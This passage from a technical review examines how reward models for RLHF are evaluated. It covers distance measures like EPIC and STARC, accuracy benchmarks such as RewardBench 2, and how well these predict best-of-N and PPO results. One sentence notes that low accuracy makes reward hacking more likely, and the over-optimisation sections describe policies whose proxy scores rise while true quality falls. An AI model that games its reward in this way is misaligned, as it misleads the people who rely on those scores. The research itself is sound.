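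The sampling error also has little effect on the correlation if both reward models score the same responses. With k responses per prompt, subtracting the sample average shrinks both variances and the covariance by the same factor on average, (k − 1)/k, so the factor roughly cancels. This holds even with two responses, when the correlation becomes the correlation between the two models' score differences.

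Some researchers already compare reward models within prompts, though they don't call these comparisons reward distances. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how different reward models rank 7,530 items as responses to the same prompt. Each prompt gets separate rankings; one prompt asks for the best thing, for example, and another asks for the worst. The paper compares rankings using Kendall's τ, which depends only on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order. It also compares the models' rankings with human rankings of the same items.

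### The missing reference

In most RLHF, the ground truth would be what people value, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes developers cannot query directly. Yu and colleagues recommend distance metrics for datasets that contain ground-truth rewards, but preference datasets record which response someone preferred, not the numerical scores that a Pearson distance needs.

Researchers often use another reward model as the "gold" reference. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. This lets researchers measure both reward error and regret. But models trained from the same starting model on mostly the same data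 probably share some faults, and neither measurement can reveal a fault that the gold model has too. The triangle inequality could bound a learned model's distance from human judgement only if someone knew how far the gold model was from it.

A larger model isn't always a better reference. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compares CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, with GPT-4o, a much larger general model, on a set of difficult comparisons. For translations into Chinese, CometKiwi picked the better one 86% of the time and GPT-4o 80%. For translations from Chinese into English, CometKiwi was right only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

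Gehrmann also argues that no single number can represent the value of a text, and that reward models built for one organisation's policies, such as when to refuse a request, are inherently not comparable with others. One can still calculate a distance between two such models, but a large distance may come from their different aims, so one cannot treat it as either model's error.

### The number of queries

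EPIC's quick setting needs about 16.7 million queries. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes an RLHF run with 20,000 training steps and a batch size of 32, or about 640,000 scored responses. EPIC would query the reward model about 26 times as often as the training it is meant to replace. It would also query the reference reward equally often, and a person scoring one response a minute would need about 32 years of nonstop work to answer those queries.

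The difference in computing time would be smaller than a factor of 26, because the training run also has to generate the responses and update the policy. Still, every query here runs a large neural network, whereas a query in PointMass evaluates a simple formula.

Centring rewards separately for each prompt avoids most of this computation, because it doesn't require combining every sample with every other. With 1,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, the comparison takes 16,000 queries per reward model, or 2.5% of the queries in the documented run. The amount of computation is therefore an objection to using EPIC unchanged, but not to using an adapted distance.

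### Scale and the penalty

EPIC and STARC ignore positive scale because doubling a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. Doubling does change the optimal policy when training includes a penalty with weight β, because the formula for that policy contains r/β. Multiplying the reward by 4 therefore has the same effect as dividing β by 4. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that when optimisation is strong, a small gap between two scores can shift a lot of probability, which magnifies errors that looked minor while the reward was being learned.

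The following example uses invented numbers. For one prompt, the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.495 each and response C a probability of 0.01. Only A is good. The learned reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 3. The last three rows show the optimal policies for β = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
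| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | 0.727 | 0.267 | 0.005 |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.098 |
| Policy trained on 4 × the learned reward | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.983 |

The average true reward is the probability of A. Training on the learned reward raises it from 0.495 to 0.659, not far below the 0.727 that training on the true reward would give. Training on the learned reward multiplied by 4 lowers it to 0.016. But the Pearson distance between the learned and true rewards, with each response weighted by its reference probability, is 0.278 in both cases.

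Weighting the three responses equally would raise the distance to 0.77, a clearer warning about C. But the distance would still be the same for both versions of the learned reward, even though training on one improves the policy and training on the other ruins it.

The scale of a reward model trained on preferences isn't arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry model converts reward gaps into predicted preference probabilities. With a gap of 1, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scored response is 73%, and with a gap of 4 it is 98%. If 73% is right, multiplying the rewards by 4 makes the model overconfident, and it will assign lower probability to new human choices on average. A tester could detect this from preference data, but not by using a distance that divides out scale.

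How much this matters depends on the training method. Developers can adjust β for each reward model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists normalising the scores as a common step, which would undo the multiplication by 4. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, originally divided the centred scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which also removes scale. Wen and colleagues define regret among policies whose KL from the starting model stays below a fixed limit. Rescaling the reward doesn't change which policy is best under such a limit, so a distance that ignores scale suits that definition much better than it suits training with a fixed β.

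The amount of optimisation matters even when scale doesn't. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so in the example it returns C whenever C is among the N responses. The average true reward is 0.90 with four responses and 0.37 with 100. A single distance that doesn't take N into account can't predict both results.

### The case for an adapted distance

The one-step problem formally meets *STARC*'s requirement of finitely many states and actions, because a length limit makes the number of prompts and responses finite, though enormous. *STARC*'s upper bound on regret also remains useful with a KL penalty. The bound covers any change of policy that doesn't lower the learned reward. The penalised optimum never has a lower learned reward than the reference model, because the reference model has a KL of zero. The bound therefore limits how much true reward training can lose.

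Coverage is difficult because the theorem requires a norm that gives some weight to every possible response, including texts that will never appear in samples from the reference model. If C had a probability of one in a billion, it would almost certainly be missing from the comparison, but a policy trained under a weak penalty could still learn to write it. Sampling from trained policies would give better coverage, but it would require training those policies first.

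A tester could also use the formula for the penalised optimum to predict the outcome without a distance, by drawing responses from the reference model, weighting each one by exp(r(x, y)/β) and taking the weighted average of their gold scores. This accounts for both the scale and β, and with enough responses it would give 0.659 and 0.016 in the example. But rare responses with high scores are a problem for this method too. A sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing C, and the estimate for the multiplied reward would then be about 0.98 instead of 0.016.

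### Attempts on language models

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC, DARD and STARC among the ways to evaluate RLHF reward models, but no published study appears to have calculated EPIC or DARD between two such models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports EPIC distances for control rewards that language models wrote as code, rather than for RLHF reward models.

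#### A version of STARC for toxicity

Patel and colleagues come closest to applying one of the distances. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward, so they had a ground-truth reward they could query. They then tried to recover that reward from 20,000 pairs, each with one response from the original model and one from the detoxified model. Their method puts extra weight on "failures", the pairs that the learned reward gets wrong or scores almost equally.

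To compare rewards, they subtracted the average score, divided by the sum of the absolute deviations, and added up the absolute differences between the results. The division and the summed differences are STARC's last two steps with L₁ norms. But they subtracted one average for the whole dataset, whereas a STARC canonicalisation would subtract one for each prompt. Using a single average is defensible here because the classifier rates all texts on one absolute scale. For rewards learned from general preferences, it would leave each prompt's arbitrary constant in place.

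The paper's appendix uses the same name for a different formula, the mean squared error that remains after rescaling and shifting the ground truth to fit the learned reward. This is not a STARC distance. It depends on the learned reward's scale, and a reward model that gave every response the same score would get a perfect result of zero, because the ground truth can be scaled down towards zero.

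The table gives the results for Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters. AUC is the probability that a reward model scores a random good response above a random bad one.

| Method | AUC | "STARC" distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with true labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
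| Maximum margin, failures found without labels | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the version without labels has the smallest distance, but in the table the two versions without labels have the largest. One of those two is also the best classifier, so the best reward by classification is not the best by distance. The text also reports that distance falls by up to 24% compared with the standard methods, but the largest reduction in the table is 11%.

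Patel and colleagues also retrained a language model on the recovered rewards. Its toxicity fell to about 6% with their method and 9% with a standard one, compared with 4% for the original classifier. The retraining used a different base model from the table, so the distances and toxicity rates cannot be matched method by method to test whether distance predicts the outcome.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) takes another approach to the same ambiguity, which is that many rewards explain a language model's behaviour equally well. It estimates a probability distribution over these rewards, checks how uncertain that distribution is, and then tests the inferred reward by training a policy.

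#### Correlation and retraining in IR3

Beigi and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of reward similarity with policy training. They treated five existing reward models as ground truth and reconstructed each one's reward from policies trained on it. The reconstruction network learned to pick the trained policy's response from a set that also contained four responses from the original Llama-2-7B model. The Pearson correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, which corresponds to Pearson distances of 0.26 to 0.21.

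They then trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards with PPO, because a high average correlation could hide disagreements in the regions that matter most for training. The new policies scored between 0.06 and 0.26 points lower in true reward than the originals. Across the five cases, a higher correlation always went with a smaller shortfall, an ordering that would occur by chance only once in 120 times.

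| Ground-truth reward model | Pearson correlation | Shortfall in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| RM-HH | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| RM-Safe | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.86 | 0.26 |

This is encouraging for direct comparison, but each of the five rows scores a reconstruction of a different ground truth with its own units, so a shortfall of 0.26 in one row may be a smaller loss than 0.06 in another. Neighbouring correlations also differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, about the size of their confidence intervals, and all five reconstructions were good.

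The correlations use raw scores, but the reconstruction method compares responses only within a prompt, so it cannot determine the constant b(x). Centring the scores within each prompt would remove the effect of b(x). Dividing each shortfall by the original policy's improvement over Llama-2-7B would put the five losses on a common scale.

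## Whether offline scores predict policies trained with language-model reward models

Researchers mainly judge language-model reward models by accuracy, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes, rather than by a distance. Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the reward model gives its highest score to the answer labelled as best. It is an offline score because calculating it involves no policy training.

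### Accuracy compared with a distance

Given two answers to the same prompt, the reward model is correct if it gives the higher score to the answer with the higher true reward. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, so random scores would achieve 50%. In some benchmarks, the model must pick the best of four answers, which lowers the chance level to 25%.

Measuring accuracy requires only a label for the better answer, not the numerical reference reward that a distance requires. But accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose the true rewards of three answers are 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 1, 0.99 and 0. All three pairs are in the right order, so the accuracy is 100%, but the Pearson distance is 0.25. If the distance is zero after centring the scores within each prompt, however, every pair the comparison covers must be in the right order.

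Both measures depend on which answers they cover. A benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, often from many language models, while during policy training the reward model scores answers from one changing policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading if the two sets of answers differ a lot.

In an early test of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts policy performance, Wen and colleagues (2024) found a weak positive correlation. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and how the researchers measured accuracy affected how well it predicted performance.

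### Best-of-N with 113 reward models

The strongest evidence for offline scores comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. The sixth, Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends partly on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

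About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and a check found none of the prompts in twenty widely used tests of language models. Shared prompts would inflate the correlation between the benchmark and the tests it is supposed to predict.

They then used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, generated 16 answers to each question from seven test sets covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and following instructions. For each reward model, the researchers graded only the answer it scored highest for each question. Across the reward models, the average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores.

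This result depends on the language model that writes the answers. The researchers also tried three stronger models, but too many of the 16 answers were right. If 15 of the 16 are right, even a poor reward model will usually pick a right one, and the differences between reward models are mostly noise. The 0.87 therefore applies when enough answers are wrong to distinguish good reward models from poor ones.

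### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, starting each time from Tulu 3 8B SFT. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint's average score on nine tests, choosing from several training settings. The starting model averaged 54.1.

The table groups the reward models by how they relate to the policy. Two models share a lineage here if one was the starting point for the other or both come from the same post-training recipe. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from Llama 3.1 8B Base, but different organisations post-trained them with different recipes.

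| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

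Over all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO score is 0.72 (the correlations in this paragraph are calculated from the published scores). This positive correlation depends on three models that the researchers deliberately spoiled by flipping the preference labels. Without them, the correlation is −0.72. The benchmark still predicts best-of-16 scores for the remaining 14 models, with a correlation of 0.66.

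The nine reward models in the first row produced almost equally good policies. The model with the lowest benchmark score (49.8) produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the model with the highest (68.7) produced one that scored 59.8. The correlation within this group is about −0.25, but this is weak evidence against the benchmark because the policies' scores differ by at most 1.2 points, and part of that difference is probably chance.

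#### The effect of lineage

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling. But the policies trained with them gained at most 2.3 points over the starting model, compared with about 6 points for the nine in the first row.

Training data do not explain the gap. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT led to a PPO score of 60.4, and two built on Llama led to 54.5 and 55.8. The gap remained when the researchers lowered the KL penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.0325.

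Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share the policy's lineage. However, all 17 runs started from the same policy, so the Llama-based reward models may work poorly for PPO with any policy. Training a Llama policy on both kinds of reward model would show whether the mismatch causes the problem.

Using another accuracy benchmark would not have helped. The Llama-based models also scored high on RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Across the same 17 reward models, scores on these benchmarks had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores.

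### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

Best-of-N sampling is almost the same task as the benchmark. In both, a reward model picks the best answer from a small, fixed set, and only the order of the scores matters. Best-of-N sampling also involves no training, so optimiser problems can't affect the result.

Best-of-N sampling also limits how much the reward model can change the output, because it can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as it was originally. If the language model writes a certain bad answer once in a million times, best-of-16 sampling will return it at most 16 times in a million, however high the reward model scores it.

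PPO has no such limit. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. Malik and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs, so a gap of 1 would multiply the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Real training stops long before the optimum, but an answer that 16 samples would almost never include can still become common.

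#### Training without a KL penalty

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the same six reward models by direct comparison and by policy training. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model picks the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two well-written answers from Gemini 3 Flash, one that meets the user's criteria and one that avoids them. For policy training, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using PPO without a KL penalty. A larger language model then scored the policy's answers against each user's criteria on a scale from 0 to 1.

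Before training, the policy averaged 0.14 over the three subject areas. Best-of-16 sampling raised the average to between 0.18 and 0.23 with every reward model. After PPO, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.33. PPO lowered the policy's score with two of the six reward models and more than doubled it with two others.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the second-highest benchmark accuracy of the six reward models on questions about society and culture, at 72%. PPO with this reward model reduced the policy's score in that area from 0.14 to 0.02, but raised it from 0.15 to 0.36 on questions about lifestyle. Best-of-16 sampling improved the score in both areas.

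#### Over-optimisation curves

Policies often improve early in training and then get worse, even though the reward model's scores keep rising. This is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on preference data labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking both models' scores.

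As optimisation increases, the proxy's score keeps climbing while the gold score levels off or falls. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two scores as the amount of over-optimisation. According to the summary in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it.

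A single offline score cannot describe how a policy's performance changes over the course of training. If one reward model improves the policy quickly and then makes it worse, while another improves it slowly for much longer, the first will look better after a short training run and the second after a long one. No fixed ranking of the two can be right in both cases. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy alone did not fully reflect over-optimisation.

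Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any decline later in training. A team that trains for a fixed number of steps without repeatedly testing the policy might see larger differences between reward models than Malik and colleagues did.

### How low reward variance slows training

Reward models can also fail in the opposite way, by hardly changing the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can fail this way when its reward variance is low, meaning that it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write.

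The argument is easiest to follow for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, where a higher number makes that answer more likely.

1. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust these numbers to raise the average score. Without the KL penalty, the slope for an answer y is π(y|x) × (r(x, y) − r̄), where r̄ is the average score of the policy's answers to x.
2. If the variance is low, every slope is small. Likely answers have scores close to r̄. An unlikely answer may have an extreme score, but its slope also contains its tiny probability. The squares of the slopes add up to no more than the variance, because π² is never larger than π.
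3. Small slopes could still grow quickly once training begins. The paper rules this out by proving that the higher derivatives are small as well, so the slopes stay small for a long time.
4. The policy therefore barely moves, and neither does its average reward under any reward function, including the true one.

For realistic language models, which generate an answer token by token, the paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the starting variance averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

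#### A worked example

In this invented example, A is the best answer to a prompt and C is the worst. The first policy writes A and B equally often and C almost never. The second writes A and C equally often and B almost never.

| | A | B | C | Accuracy | Variance, first policy | Variance, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | | | |
| Reward model 1 | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 100% | 0.0001 | 1 |
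| Reward model 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 67% | 1 | 0.25 |

Both reward models push the first policy towards A. The strength of the push depends on the gap between the scores of A and B, which is 0.02 for model 1 and 2 for model 2, so training starts 100 times as fast with model 2, even though it is less accurate. Model 2's mistake about B and C does no harm because the policy hardly ever writes C.

For the second policy, the speed of learning depends on the reward gap between A and C. This gap is 2 for model 1 and 1 for model 2, so the policy now learns faster from model 1, the more accurate model. The ranking of the two reward models reverses when only the policy changes, so a single leaderboard cannot be right for every policy.

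A distance would not detect the difference either. The Pearson distance from the true reward, weighted by the answers that either policy writes, is practically zero for both reward models because it divides out the size of the gap.

Rescaling the reward model does not always solve the problem. Dividing model 1's scores by their standard deviation over A, B and C leaves the gap between A and B at about 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation over the policy's own answers would widen the gap, but would also magnify any noise in the scores.

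#### How far the theorem goes

The paper also proves that, for any starting policy of the simplified kind, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one whose accuracy is at most 2/n, where n is the number of possible answers. A reward model with accuracy that low can still put a good answer first. For example, if it puts the best answer first and orders all the others backwards, it ranks only the n − 1 pairs containing the best answer correctly, out of n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives an accuracy of 2/n.

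These results assume exact gradients and very small training steps. Experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. Training on a proxy reward model sometimes gave better results than training on the ground-truth reward, because the proxy separated the policy's answers more clearly. Shaping similarly made the true reward easier to optimise in Bouncing Balls.

Low accuracy still matters because it makes reward hacking more likely. The theorem concerns the speed of training, so an accurate reward model that trains a policy slowly might catch up if training continued long enough.

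Reward variance could explain the lineage effect in *RewardBench 2*. PPO needs clear gaps between the scores as well as the right order. If the Llama-based reward models rank Tulu's answers correctly but give them similar scores, they would do well in best-of-16 sampling and barely move the policy in PPO, which is what happened. But they could also have faults that appear only after the policy has moved away from its original answers. Measuring the variance of their scores on the policy's answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

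### Checking the reasons as well as the choice

Some newer reward models are language models that write a comparison of two answers before choosing one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the written reasons predict training results better than the choices do.

The first comparison was between two such reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward was 1 if the reward model chose the policy's answer over another language model's answer and −1 if it did not. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average test score kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B, a difference that the reward models' accuracies did not predict.

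The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of answers and check whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive reason. Their fidelity score is the share of pairs with both the right choice and a matching reason. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, RRM-32B made the right choice for 74.7% of pairs, but its fidelity score was only 30.6%. Qwen3-14B made the right choice for 74.1% and had a fidelity score of 44.5%.

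Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tested with PPO, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy's average score, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy. The correlations were 0.924 and 0.382 on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and 0.963 and 0.220 on the human-preference part of PPE. Frick and colleagues, who built PPE in 2024, compared reward models with policies trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of preferences. Lai and colleagues consider that test limited because direct preference optimisation, unlike PPO, does not use new answers from the policy as it changes.

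#### Doubts about the fidelity score

The fidelity score's lead over accuracy is smaller than it looks, because much of accuracy's apparent failure comes from one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Lai and colleagues do not report how many reward models the correlations cover, but it was probably seven. Six have published policy scores, and adding RRM-32B with an assumed policy score of about 54.8 reproduces five of the six correlations.

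The policy and the other six reward models are all versions of Qwen3, while a different team built RRM-32B. This difference could have contributed to RRM-32B's failure.

Two of the six reward models were also trained to give reasons that match Gemini's explanations, which is nearly what the fidelity score measures. They had the best fidelity scores in their size class and produced the best policies. This suggests the training method works, but is weaker evidence that the score would predict results for reward models made in other ways.

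Fidelity ranked one pair of the remaining models incorrectly, while accuracy ranked it correctly. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B further using only preference labels, its accuracy rose slightly on all three benchmarks and its fidelity fell on all three. The policy trained with the updated model averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with the original, but this difference may be due to chance.

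The fidelity score also depends on Gemini's judgements of which reasons are good. On 53 cases, these judgements largely agreed with those of human annotators, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement) of 0.90 out of 1. The fidelity score cannot be applied to a reward model that outputs only a number.

### Correlations from six or seven reward models

Ma and colleagues ranked their six reward models by benchmark accuracy and compared this ranking with the results of training. The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Two existing benchmarks for personalised answers had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14. Ma and colleagues therefore call their benchmark a faithful predictor.

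Six reward models are too few to support that claim. If the benchmark ranked them at random, the correlation would still be at least 0.37 about one time in four and at least 0.26 about one time in three. The researchers defend the ranking by noting that they measured each accuracy on 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject area. That many pairs makes the accuracies precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

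The table shows how much the correlations in these studies depend on a few reward models. Those for Ma and colleagues are rank correlations and the others are Pearson correlations. The last column is calculated from the published scores, as are the correlation of 0.72 and the number of reward models for Lai and colleagues.

| Study and offline score | Reward models | Use | Correlation | Left out | Correlation without them |
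|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, accuracy | 17 | PPO | 0.72 | Three trained on flipped labels | −0.72 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Probably 7 | PPO | 0.37 | RRM-32B | 0.81 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Probably 7 | PPO | 0.95 | RRM-32B | 0.90 |
| Ma and colleagues, accuracy | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 | internlm2-1_8b-reward | 0.70 |
| Ma and colleagues, accuracy | 6 | PPO | 0.37 | internlm2-1_8b-reward | 0.90 |

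Leaving out a model that does not fit the trend changes the correlation, but the new value is not necessarily the true one. The changes show only that these studies cannot settle how well accuracy predicts PPO results. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.37 among seven independent models is about −0.5 to 0.9.

The model left out in the last two rows averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing, but came second of the six in both best-of-16 sampling and PPO. One possible reason is that the benchmark contains only good answers that differ in how well they suit the user, while a policy with half a billion parameters writes many poor answers. A reward model may be able to identify poor answers even if it can't tell which of two good answers suits the user better.

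#### Shared base models

Reward models built on the same base model tend to have similar strengths, so they are not fully independent evidence. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models from a handful of base models and two main sets of preference data. Many of these are probably among the 113 in the best-of-N test, which would then provide less evidence than a test of 113 independent models.

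Differences between base models can raise the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-N results. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct did better on the benchmark's mathematics questions than much larger ones built on Llama and Tulu. If they also pick better mathematical answers in best-of-N sampling, the agreement may only reflect which base model is good at mathematics. A correlation across many base models therefore doesn't show whether the benchmark can rank reward models built on the same one, which is what someone who has already chosen a base model needs to know.

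It can also make a correlation negative. In the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, the three Llama-based reward models had high accuracy but produced poor policies. These three models account for much of the −0.72 correlation. Among the nine Tulu-based models with suitable training data, accuracy and policy quality were almost unrelated.

### What offline scores are good for

RewardBench 2, an offline benchmark, takes about 8 minutes to score a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters and about 30 minutes for one with 70 billion. A developer can therefore test dozens of candidates before starting a single PPO run.

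Offline scores are easy to reproduce. Two teams that run the same reward model on the same answers should get nearly the same accuracy. PPO results vary more because they also depend on the starting policy, the training prompts, the KL penalty and the random seed.

Accuracy works well for early screening. Among the Tulu-based reward models trained on similar prompts, the nine with benchmark scores of at least 49.8 all produced policies that scored about 60. The three with lower scores produced policies that scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The gap is wide enough to justify rejecting a very inaccurate reward model without training a policy on it, although the exact cutoff may differ for other policies and benchmarks.

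A developer can use the scores for separate domains to find what to fix. In the best-of-N test, the mathematics score predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Gehrmann questions the value of general benchmarks because they are less informative about rules specific to one organisation. A developer with such rules would need a test set that reflects them.

For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a new reward model from their own policy's lineage, using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, rather than use the high-scoring model itself. Their results support avoiding the high-scoring model better than they support copying its recipe. Tulu-based reward models trained on the combined preference data had higher benchmark scores than those trained on Tulu's data alone. But policies averaged 60.0 with the combined-data reward models and 60.1 with the Tulu-data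 ones, so the higher-scoring recipe did not lead to better policies.
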